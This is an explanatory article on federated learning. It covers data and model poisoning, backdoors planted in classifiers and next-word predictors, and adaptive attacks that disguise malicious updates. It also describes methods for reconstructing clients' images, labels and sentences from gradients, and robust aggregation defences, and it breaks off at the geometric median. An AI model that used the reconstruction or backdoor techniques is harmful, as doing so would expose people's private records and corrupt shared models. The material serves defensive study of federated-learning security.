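# Defending federated learning by inspecting model updates instead of client data

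## What the server sees in federated learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and keep to themselves. Each party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the change that training made to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server combines these changes, sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is very useful for training keyboards and photo apps but also very private.

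Clients can be institutions as well as phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, mention hospitals that train jointly on medical records and banks that build fraud detectors together. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call training across phones cross-device and training across hospitals or banks cross-silo. A cross-device system draws on a million clients or more, each of which will probably take part only once. A cross-silo system typically has between 2 and 100 clients, which the server can identify individually and which take part repeatedly.

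In both settings, the server never sees the clients' data, so it has to detect a broken or hostile client from that client's change to the model, which is a very long list of numbers with no explanation attached. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues used for reading handwritten digits had 1,663,370 parameters. Researchers have been trying to work out how much such a list reveals about a client's conduct and about its data.

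### One training round

A round starts when the server picks some clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on wi-fi. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of clients at 50 to 5,000 per round. The server sends each client the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and returns a model update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and begins the next round. Training a phone model takes between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

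In symbols, let $w_t$ be the parameters at the start of round $t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, the clients in the round hold $n$ between them, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss (a measure of error) of a model with parameters $w$ on client $k$'s examples. In the simplest scheme, federated SGD, each client calculates one gradient, $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, which points in the direction that raises its loss fastest. The server takes a step the other way, with a step size $\eta$:

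$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

One gradient per round makes poor use of a slow connection. Federated averaging therefore has each client take many such steps on its own, until it arrives at a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages the local models, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

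Some systems have clients send $w_{t+1}^k$ and others have them send the difference $\Delta_k$. The choice doesn't affect inspection, since the server knows $w_t$ and can compute the difference itself. McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-gradient scheme.

The two kinds of update are quite different, though, for anyone who wants to judge clients. A gradient is the result of one calculation, at a model the server sent out. The result of local training is a sum of many gradients, and the client calculated all but the first at intermediate models that never left its device. A phone that goes through 600 examples five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps, but the server sees only the starting and final models. With local training, two honest clients' updates can differ because their data differ, because one took more steps,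 or because they shuffled their examples differently.

Even the weight $n_k$ comes from the client. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a known form of cheating in which a client trains on a small dataset and passes it off as a large one to collect a bigger reward.

### Who may misbehave, and how

Researchers call a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing, if it may send anything, through fault or malice. Faults are probably more common than malice. Avent and colleagues give the example of a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of every image on a device, which the server cannot directly detect.

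Deliberate attackers can intervene in two places. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data and then trains normally. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated 50 clients jointly training an image classifier. Some of the clients had relabelled all their pictures of airplanes as birds. These malicious clients didn't change the training code, so the attack required no expertise. The share of real airplanes that the finished model recognised fell by about 10 percentage points when 10% of the clients were malicious, and by 48 points when 30% were.

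In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure or the update itself. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. Averaging shrinks any one client's contribution, but a client that controls its own update can enlarge it beforehand to compensate. In the paper's test on a next-word predictor with 80,000 participants, model poisoning with 8 compromised clients was as effective as data poisoning with 400.

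Every data-poisoning attack produces an altered update, so data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning, and apparently a weaker one. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites measurements in which averaging diluted mislabelled data until the attack had very little effect. This is consistent with the results of Tolpegin and colleagues, whose larger effects required at least a tenth of the clients to be compromised. That would mean a hundred thousand phones in a network of a million, but only one hospital in a consortium of ten.

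Attackers also have different goals. Untargeted attacks make the model worse overall. In a sign-flipping attack, for example, the client computes an honest gradient and submits its negative, so that the server's step raises the loss instead of lowering it. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this attack in its benchmark of attacks and defences. Other attackers plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model err only on inputs they choose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird but is otherwise as accurate as before, so checking only its overall accuracy would not reveal the backdoor.

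Relabelling a whole class falls between these. When Tolpegin and colleagues had 40 per cent of clients relabel dogs as cats, the model recognised no dogs, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built one by adding a term to the attacker's training objective that penalises looking anomalous, so that the malicious model learns the backdoor and the disguise together. (Some authors use "adaptive" in a weaker sense, for an attacker that merely changes its behaviour from round to round.) Defences tend to be public, so one that stops only attackers who are unaware of it offers limited protection.

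Some clients skip the training without intending to do damage. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019) gives a motive: clients may receive money, or the right to use the finished model, in return for contributing. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, consider the problem most serious where data are scarce and the model is commercially valuable. The simplest free-riders return the model unchanged, so that $\Delta_k = 0$, which basic checks catch. More careful ones add random noise so that the update looks like the result of training. The free-riders in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) are even harder to detect, because they own real data and may train honestly in the early rounds before they stop.

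The server may also be an attacker. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) distinguishes an honest-but-curious party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private facts from what it sees, from a malicious one, which may depart from the protocol in any way. An honest-but-curious server would run every round correctly but study each client's update for private facts.

*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that research on privacy and research on poisoning developed under incompatible assumptions. Privacy research assumes that the server and the clients are all honest-but-curious, which rules out poisoning. Poisoning research assumes malicious clients and an honest server that may read whatever it receives. A real consortium has to worry about both privacy and poisoning at once.

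### The hospital with the unusual patients

If each client received training examples at random, the expected value of its loss, $F_k(w)$, would equal the overall loss. Statisticians call such data IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients hold heterogeneous (non-IID) data, since one person's typing, for example, doesn't represent everyone's. McMahan and colleagues allow that a client's loss may be an "arbitrarily bad approximation" to the overall one.

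Suppose twenty hospitals are training a model to read chest scans. Nineteen see a rare lung disease once or twice a year. The twentieth is the national referral centre for it, and three quarters of its scans show the disease. The update it computes from those scans pushes the model strongly towards that diagnosis, while the other nineteen updates push mildly away from it. In every round, the server receives an outlying update from the referral centre, always in the same direction.

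Suppose a twenty-first client labels ordinary pneumonia scans as the rare disease. Its update also pushes the model strongly towards that diagnosis. The two updates will differ, and much of the research involves looking for that difference. The most direct way to tell which client mislabelled its scans would be to look at them, but the server doesn't have them.

Telling unusual honest clients from attackers is the central difficulty of the subject. If the server rejects the referral centre's updates, the model will miss the rare disease, even though those patients were the best reason for inviting that hospital. Avent and colleagues warn that a defence used with phones may likewise mistake a long tail of unusual users for noise. But if the server tolerates outliers, attackers can pose as unusual clients. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) did this by building backdoors from inputs that hardly any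 honest client holds, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which it labelled "truck". It needed only 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients to plant them.

The defence proposed by Tolpegin and colleagues clearly separated malicious updates from honest ones when 2 to 20 per cent of clients were malicious. But their standard set-up distributed images to clients uniformly at random, so it did not test whether the defence would mistake an honest client with unusual data, such as a referral centre, for a malicious one.

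### What counts as an update-only defence

In an update-only defence, the server's only evidence about clients is the updates they send, in the current round and earlier ones. The server may combine this evidence with its own information, such as the models it sent out and the training program it asked clients to run. It may then exclude a client, give its update less weight, or change the aggregation rule, which is the formula that combines the updates into one (federated averaging is the standard choice).

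The server does not have the clients' records or labels. It supplies the training program but cannot confirm what code the clients ran. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that the frameworks of the time did nothing to verify that clients had trained correctly. The server also has no clean test set, meaning a trustworthy set of examples that resembles the clients' data, for testing each update.

That last gap is sometimes easy to fill, but people often choose federated learning because nothing in the data centre resembles the private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of chat messages, whose language is very unlike Wikipedia's.

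Quite a few published defences give the server more evidence than the model updates alone. Zhang and colleagues note that some aggregation rules assume the server owns a dataset with the same distribution as the training data. The server in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* has no client data, but it can ask clients to upload additional information alongside their updates. Both kinds of defence may be sensible, but a fair comparison with update-only defences has to account for the extra evidence.

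Updates from earlier rounds are more useful when the server can tell which clients sent them. If the same twelve banks take part in every round, the server can build up a record of each. It has hardly any history to consult when the clients are phones that take part once and carry no lasting identifier.

### Two protections that get in the way

These defenses assume that the server is allowed to read each client's update. But updates can leak sensitive information even when the raw data never leave the site, as *From Pilots to Production* (2026) stresses in its advice to institutions. Two protections against such leaks are often discussed.

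Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. If the server colludes with all the clients but one, it can subtract their updates from the sum to recover the remaining one. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) describes this as a limit of any such scheme. Without such collusion, the server cannot inspect individual updates, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes attacks easier.

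Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that one record, or one whole client, barely changes what a system releases. In its basic form, adding or removing that record or client changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Federated learning systems usually apply DP by shrinking any update that exceeds a set length, summing the updates, and adding random noise to the total, which reduces the model's accuracy somewhat.

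Daly and colleagues explain that Google's earlier system for phones used the two together because the server was untrusted and could directly access whatever clients uploaded. In its 2026 successor, phones no longer compute gradients. Instead, they upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas that can prove which code they run and that hide the data from the machine's operator.

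## What an update reveals about a client's data

The referral centre's update revealed that its patients were unusual. Under some conditions, a server can also use an update to work out how many of a client's patients have each diagnosis, or to reconstruct the scans themselves. A server looking for malicious clients would begin with the same calculations as one trying to learn about honest clients' data, so the information that makes update-only defence possible also puts clients' privacy at risk.

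### Label counts in the output layer

A classifier usually ends in a layer that computes one score $u_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{u_c} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the class on the example's label. Substituting the first formula into the second gives $\ell = -u_y + \log \sum_j e^{u_j}$. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, use its derivative:

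$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Each score includes a bias $b_c$, a constant that the layer adds at the end. Raising the bias raises the score by the same amount, so the loss has the same derivative with respect to both. For a batch of $B$ examples, of which $m_c$ carry the label $c$, the average gradient of the bias is therefore the mean predicted probability minus the label frequency:

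$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c} = \bar{p}_c - \frac{m_c}{B}$$

Suppose a client has ten examples from three classes, with label counts of 7, 2 and 1, and the model is so new that it gives every class a probability of one third. The bias gradient is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - 0.7,\ \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.2,\ \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.1\right) = (-0.367,\ 0.133,\ 0.233)$$

The server can run this backwards. Subtracting each entry from one third gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and multiplying by ten gives the counts.

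The server needs to know the mean predictions $\bar{p}_c$. This is easy in the first round if the output layer starts near zero, because the predictions are then almost uniform. Later, the server has to estimate them by running the model on similar inputs. If the client takes several local steps, the server receives a sum of gradients from models it never saw. These complications make the counts less accurate but don't hide them completely. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) list attacks that infer the number of examples in each class even from several mini-batches. They add that labels can themselves be sensitive, since they may record what someone has bought.

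In the chest-scan example, the labels are diagnoses. If an untrained model has two outputs, "rare disease" and "anything else", the referral centre's gradient for the first bias is $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$. A hospital with hardly any cases sends nearly $+0.5$. But a client that has mislabelled ordinary pneumonia as the rare disease in three quarters of its scans also sends $-0.25$. The bias gradient reveals which labels a client used, but not whether they were correct. DeepSight, a defence discussed later, nevertheless relies on this kind of leakage.

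### Recovering an input by division

In some networks, the server can recover the inputs as easily as the labels. Unit $j$ of a linear layer multiplies the input $x$ by a row of weights $w_j$ and adds a bias: $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. Let $a_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$ be the sensitivity of the loss to that unit. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = a_j x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = a_j$$

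Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns $x$, because the unknown $a_j$ cancels. For example, if the input is three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and $a_j = -0.4$, then the weight gradient is $(-0.08, -0.36, -0.20)$ and the bias gradient is $-0.4$. Their ratio is exactly the original three pixel values. This works for any unit whose $a_j$ isn't zero. If the linear layer is the first in the network, $x$ is the client's record, but if it comes later, $x$ is only an intermediate representation of the record.

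With more than one example in the batch, the same division returns a weighted mixture of the examples. Some of the weights may be negative, so the mixture may not resemble a real record. However, many networks follow the linear layer with a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever $z_j$ is negative. If a unit outputs zero for an example, that example contributes nothing to the unit's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates the unit, the division recovers that example exactly.

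Earlier attacks recovered only these isolated examples, about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker could set the network's parameters. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found a way to recover more. For each candidate that division produces, the server tries every possible label in its own copy of the model and checks whether one reproduces the observed bias gradient. A genuine example passes this check, which also reveals its label. The server then subtracts that example's gradient from the total. This may leave another unit with only one remaining example, which the server can then recover.

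In one test, a server that only observed updates from a two-layer network with 1,000 randomly initialised units recovered 99.7 per cent of the images in ImageNet batches of 64, 94.7 per cent in batches of 128, and 17.5 per cent in batches of 256. It recovered far fewer handwritten digits, with 48 per cent in batches of 64 and under 2 per cent in batches of 128. When the server could adjust the network's biases and had one batch of similar data to calibrate them, the server recovered entire batches of 512 records from smartphone motion sensors.

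The procedure recovers atypical examples first, because they activate units that few other examples do. From one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 before it stalled, most of them unusual. The rare records that make an honest client look suspicious may therefore also be the easiest to extract.

The attack requires a single gradient and a fully connected first layer, but image models usually begin with convolutional layers. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave those models and federated averaging to future work.

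### Searching for data that fits the gradient

Where division fails, an attacker can search. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient inversion in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The server starts with random noise in place of the client's data and calculates the gradient that the noise would produce. It then adjusts the noise, over and over, to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent. In symbols, if the client's real example is $(x^*, y^*)$ and $d$ is a measure of distance, the server looks for

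$$\min_{x,\,y}\ d\big(\nabla_w \ell(x, y),\ \nabla_w \ell(x^*, y^*)\big)$$

If the search goes well, the noise turns into the client's image. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) reports that the original method could accurately reconstruct images at the pixel level for batches of up to eight. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method's public code targeted fairly simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues extended the method to higher-resolution images and deeper networks. They compared only the directions of the two gradients and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth. According to Valadi and colleagues, later attacks still use essentially the same objective.

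Quite different images can produce nearly the same gradient, even when one is just the other with its patches in the wrong order, so an image that matches a client's gradient may not match the client's data. Many attackers therefore use a generative model to restrict the search to realistic images, as in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026). But the generator may fill in details that the gradient didn't contain. Du and colleagues found that a generator trained on ordinary photographs did badly on guitars drawn in an artistic or cartoon style. So a realistic reconstruction is evidence about a client's data only to the extent that the gradient, rather than the generator, determined it.

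Shorter updates can still reveal a client's data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) shortens updates by freezing most of a pretrained model and training only small added matrices. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this makes images harder to reconstruct, but also shows how a server that specifies the model can improve its reconstructions. The server adds trainable parameters that encode the position of each image patch, then uses their gradients to work out how to arrange the patches. On small images, with one image per update, this improved reconstruction by about 10 decibels, roughly a tenfold cut in squared pixel error. The gains persisted with larger batches and with a few local steps.

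Badiya and colleagues classify this server as honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture and follows the protocol. That label seems generous, since the server chose the architecture. Still, the clients would see nothing irregular, and the extra parameters have a legitimate use.

### Words, membership and group properties

Language models leak words in a simpler way. A model stores one row of numbers, an embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. When the client trains on a text, only the rows for tokens in that text enter the calculation, so all other rows have a gradient of exactly zero. The server can list the tokens in the client's text by checking which rows changed. Melis, Song and colleagues exploited this in 2019. With plain gradient descent, the leak also survives local training, because a row that never enters the calculation is still unchanged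 after 300 steps.

The leak is weaker in models that use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. Prediction gives nearly every row of the matrix a nonzero gradient, which makes it harder to tell which tokens were in the input. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) identified 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives in a model with separate matrices. In GPT-2, which shares one matrix, they found 875 of 906, but only about a fifth of the tokens on their list were actually in the input. Small models meant for phones usually share the matrix.

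In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record tries to find out whether a client trained on it, which doesn't require reconstructing any data. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a passive and an active version. A passive attacker observes gradients and trains a separate model to recognise the traces that training records leave in them. An active attacker first alters the shared model to raise its loss on the record. If a client holds the record, that client's next round of training will tend to lower the loss again. When a model is trained only on patients with a certain disease, a positive result implies that the person in the record has the disease.

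An attacker uses property inference to learn about a group of records. To find out whether a hospital's scans come mostly from children, for example, the attacker collects one set of children's scans and one of adults', computes the gradients for each set, and checks which gradients the hospital's update resembles more. The property may be unrelated to the model's task. Both attacks require the attacker to supply some data, either the record in question or a reference set. But they need much less information from the update than a full reconstruction does, because the attacker only needs the answer to a yes-or-no question.

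### A client that recovers other clients' sentences

So far the attacker has been a server that sees each client's update separately. Shrikanth and colleagues studied a harder case: a client that follows the protocol and sees only the successive versions of the shared model. If there are $c$ clients and the server takes a plain average, the change in the model divided by the step size gives the average gradient $G$. The curious client knows its own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$ and can remove it:

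$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

The remainder $R$ is the average gradient of everyone else. It combines all their sentences, with nothing to mark which client wrote which.

The best earlier text attacks tested whether a given token fits within the space spanned by a linear layer's gradient. This test works because the gradient is built from that layer's inputs. Once the batch contains about as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the length of its internal vectors), the gradient can span the whole space and every token passes. An average over several clients easily includes more tokens than that.

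Shrikanth and colleagues recover clients' sentences in stages. They first use the embedding rows to list the tokens that appear anywhere in the clients' texts. They then build candidate sentences word by word, favouring continuations that fit the gradient of the output layer and to which the language model assigns high probability. For each candidate, they compute the gradient it would have produced and look for it in $R$. A real sentence should show up at the same strength at several of its words, including one near the end, which rules out fragments. Finally, they subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences and search the remainder again.

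This method recovered up to 80.2 per cent of the other clients' sentences word for word, from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. In one standard test, four clients contributed 32 short movie-review sentences each. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 exactly and accepted no false ones. The first pass found 51, and repeated subtraction exposed the other 49. From a collection of office emails, the attack recovered postal addresses, phone numbers and a remark about a doctor's appointment. The earlier attacks run for comparison recovered no complete sentence in any setting.

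The conditions are restrictive, though:

- Clients fine-tune all the model's parameters, so the attack as designed doesn't cover LoRA.
- The model has a "parallel-residual" design, in which two components of each block work side by side. The tests used Pythia and GPT-J, which have it. A reduced version of the attack on GPT-2, which doesn't, recovered only 38 sentences across all the tests, and a third of those it accepted were wrong.
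- Each client contributes one raw gradient, computed at the model the server sent out, and the server applies a plain average.
- The texts are short. In a test with 32 emails, recovery was complete up to 48 tokens per text and dropped sharply at 96.

Recovery also approached zero for very large averages. Adding random noise to the gradients stopped the attack at every level tested, and so did using the FedAdam optimiser on the server, which rescales each parameter's change. Clipping, which shortens long gradients, made no difference.

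Shrikanth and colleagues also report that recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. This is hard to reconcile with a method that assumes one gradient per client. It could happen if the learning rates were so low that the local models barely changed, since several tiny steps from the same place add up to one larger step. The result doesn't establish that ordinary federated averaging is exposed, but it is a serious warning for a small group of organisations that fine-tune a language model by exchanging gradients, because any participant could be the attacker.

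A server that sees individual gradients is in a stronger position, and noise may not stop it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same geometric fact as the earlier text attacks. Those attacks accept or reject each token outright, so a little noise can make them reject the right ones. TIGER instead adjusts the embeddings gradually until they fit the space as closely as possible. On a version of Google's Gemma 3 model, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the original text, stayed above 70 per cent under modest noise that reduced the strongest earlier attack's score to almost nothing. So when noise defeats one attack, the reason may only be that the attack was brittle.

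A curious client might also send poisoned updates to reconstruct its peers' data, an attack studied by Yue and colleagues. They found that standard defences against poisoning or leakage sometimes improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15 per cent. This may be partly because a rule that discards most updates leaves fewer clients in the average, so each remaining client is less well hidden.

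### Servers that tamper with the model

A malicious server can send clients a model designed to make their updates more revealing. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reviews these attacks and argues that none is both highly effective and hard to detect in realistic conditions. The crudest attacks insert a large linear layer at the front of the network so that the division trick works on raw inputs. If the client already has a fixed architecture, common software will raise an error or ignore the extra layer. A phone that runs whatever training program the server sends would need an explicit check. Other attacks keep the architecture but set the early layers to pass images through unchanged. A client can notice this by inspecting the parameters.

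In SEER, an attack from 2024, the server trains the model to leak data, together with a secret decoder, so the parameters show no obvious signs of tampering. It can extract one image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li trace its success to batch normalisation, which rescales each example using the average and spread of the whole batch. An attacker who selects an example by a fixed criterion, such as a certain range of brightness, finds exactly one match in a large batch only about 37 per cent of the time. Batch normalisation lets the attacker use a relative criterion instead, such as the darkest image in the batch, which almost always picks out exactly one. As a result, SEER succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

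SEER needs the model to use batch normalisation, which many newer models don't. It also needs the client to take just one training step, because further training overwrites the server's adjustments. These are good reasons to doubt that SEER would work on a typical network of phones, but they don't apply to a consortium that still uses batch normalisation and exchanges single gradients.

Wang and Li also propose a check that clients can run. Before training, the client takes five practice steps on 128 of its own examples and looks for abnormal changes in the layers that attackers usually target. The check takes less than a second. In their main test, the warning score rose to nearly 100 billion under attack and stayed below 4,000 for an honest model. But that test used an older attack that an existing check also caught, so it is little evidence that the new check would catch subtler tampering.

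*The Gradient Puppeteer* (2025) challenges the idea that these attacks can't be both far-reaching and stealthy. It presents an attack that covers every example in a batch and scores 45 per cent better than its predecessors on D-SNR, a standard measure of stealth that checks whether one example dominates the gradient of any layer. Wang and Li found a few months later that D-SNR can miss even a conspicuous inserted layer, so a good score doesn't prove that clients would notice nothing. It is still unknown whether a well-designed client-side check would catch the new attack.

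### How practical is reconstruction?

Du and colleagues think the literature has exaggerated the threat from honest-but-curious servers. Most demonstrations assume that a client puts all its data into one batch and sends a single gradient. Under federated averaging, the client's update is the sum of many gradients, so an attacker who treats it as a single gradient is matching the wrong target, and the error grows with every step.

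They measured this on batches of eight small images, using a perceptual distance that is zero for identical images. They regard anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The distance was 0.005 after one local step, 0.04 after two, 0.12 after four and 0.23 after eight. The phone in the earlier example took 300 steps. In a related test with mini-batches, the reconstruction failed even when the attacker knew the batch size and other training details.

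The size of the gradient also limits what an attacker can recover from it. If a batch contains more numbers than the gradient does, some other batch must produce the same gradient. A batch of 64 colour images at 128 by 128 pixels contains 3,145,728 numbers, nearly twice the number of parameters in McMahan and colleagues' digit-reading network. In practice, attacks fail well before this point. Du and colleagues found that they worked well only for batches of fewer than about 30 images, at resolutions below 64 by 64. Even recognisable results lacked the private details; a reconstructed clock, for example, had the right outline but didn't show the time.

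Reconstruction also depends on the stage of training. Du and colleagues attacked nine image models throughout 100 rounds of training and succeeded only in the early rounds. For one model, reconstruction failed permanently after about 15 rounds. Early in training, the gradient changes smoothly as the input changes, so the search can move gradually towards the right image. Later, the gradient changes erratically. This finding doesn't seem to apply to text, since Shrikanth and colleagues and Kalikman and colleagues both attacked language models that had already been extensively pretrained.

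Attackers can partly adapt to local training. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports recovering around half of a client's images in some settings where the client makes several passes over its data, compared with about a tenth for previous attacks. A few local steps therefore don't guarantee privacy, but no result here comes close to reconstructing a batch of images from hundreds of steps on a well-trained model.

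Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker nearly every advantage: each update came from one image and one training step, and the attacker knew the correct label. Of the six kinds of modern image classifier they attacked, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture at full resolution. They recovered nothing from three object detectors when clients trained in the normal way.

An attack may fail only because it is badly designed, so Valadi and colleagues also tested whether the gradient points towards the right answer at all. They moved from random noise to the true image in small steps, and at each point compared the next step with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step improves the match more than the step towards the true image, a search has little to guide it. For one detector in normal training, this happened 97 per cent of the time. When the same detector used fixed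 normalisation statistics, it never happened, and the attack produced a faint but visible image. Small design choices like this one decided several of the outcomes, so it is risky to assume that an untested model is safe.

Their conclusion is convincing but limited to images, honest-but-curious servers, and attackers without a generative model of the client's data. It does not contradict the successful attacks described above, most of which target text, use networks with a fully connected first layer, or let the server shape the model. A server that receives the result of long local training on photographs can probably learn rough label proportions but not the photographs. A server or fellow client that receives single gradients from a language model may be able to read the text.

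Organisations have to decide which of these cases applies to them, and a mistake in either direction is harmful. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Their data were tables of patient records, whereas the reassuring experiments used images. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records from a single gradient without tampering with the model.

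## Judging updates by comparing them with one another

A server with no data of its own can still compare each client's update with the others. Many defences do so by treating each update as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The norm $\|\Delta_k\|$ of client $k$'s update is the point's distance from the origin, which measures the size of the proposed change. The distance between two points measures how much the two updates differ. Most of these defences assume that more than half of the clients are honest and that honest updates lie fairly close together.

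Let $K$ be the number of clients in a round, $f$ the number of malicious ones, and $d$ the number of parameters. Ordinary averaging fails even when $f = 1$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client that knows the other updates can set any fixed weighted average to any value. Suppose a model has one parameter, and four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, which add up to 4.3. An attacker who wants the average of all five updates to be −5 sends −25 − 4.3 = −29.3.

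### Capping the length of an update

Attackers often enlarge their updates so that a backdoor survives averaging. In norm clipping, the server chooses a bound $M$ and scales any longer update down to length $M$, without changing its direction:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

Each client can then contribute at most $M/K$ to the average, and $f$ malicious clients at most $fM/K$. The possible damage grows with each attacker, but there is no number of attackers at which clipping suddenly fails. The server's work is proportional to $Kd$, as it is for averaging.

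Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set bound, on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, one of them an attacker trying to make the model classify certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the bound, but had to multiply its update by about 30 to offset the averaging, so a bound of 3 limited the original change to about 0.1. That bound stopped the backdoor and hardly affected the model's ordinary accuracy, since in most rounds 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2. With a bound of 5 the backdoor worked, although adding a little random noise weakened it. The paper doesn't explain how to choose the bound.

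A bound that works on one task may be much less effective on another. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate from 90 to 26 per cent on small photographs, but three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

### Medians and trimmed means

The server can also replace the average with a statistic that extreme values barely affect. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two, both of which handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $K$ values that clients sent for parameter $j$. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest share $\beta$ of those values and averages the remaining set $U_j$:

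$$\text{trimmed mean}_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)K}\sum_{k \in U_j} \Delta_{k,j}$$

Suppose the fifth client in the example sends 10. The mean rises to 2.86, but the median is 1.1. Trimming the lowest and highest values, 0.9 and 10, leaves three that average 1.13.

If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median always stays within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean needs $\beta$ to be at least the share of malicious clients and less than one half, so the server has to guess how many attackers there are. Both methods require little computation. Finding a median takes time proportional to $K$ for each parameter, and sorting the values for trimming takes slightly more.

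Yin and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on 40 machines, two of which relabelled every digit $y$ as $9-y$. The attack reduced accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent when updates were averaged. Accuracy under attack was 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean. The machines held random shares of the same dataset, so honest updates differed only by chance.

Even under those conditions, some damage is unavoidable. If each client holds $N$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of clients is malicious, Yin and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

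$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}$$

for the bowl-shaped losses they analysed. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is the attackers' share of the damage, and it shrinks as clients hold more data, because honest updates then cluster more tightly and leave less room to hide. The trimmed mean reaches this limit. The median has an extra error of order $1/N$, which matters mainly when each client has few examples, as phones often do.

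The geometric median treats each update as a whole instead of one parameter at a time. It is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to the updates, where $\alpha_k$ is client $k$'s weight:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k\,\|z - \Delta_k\|$$

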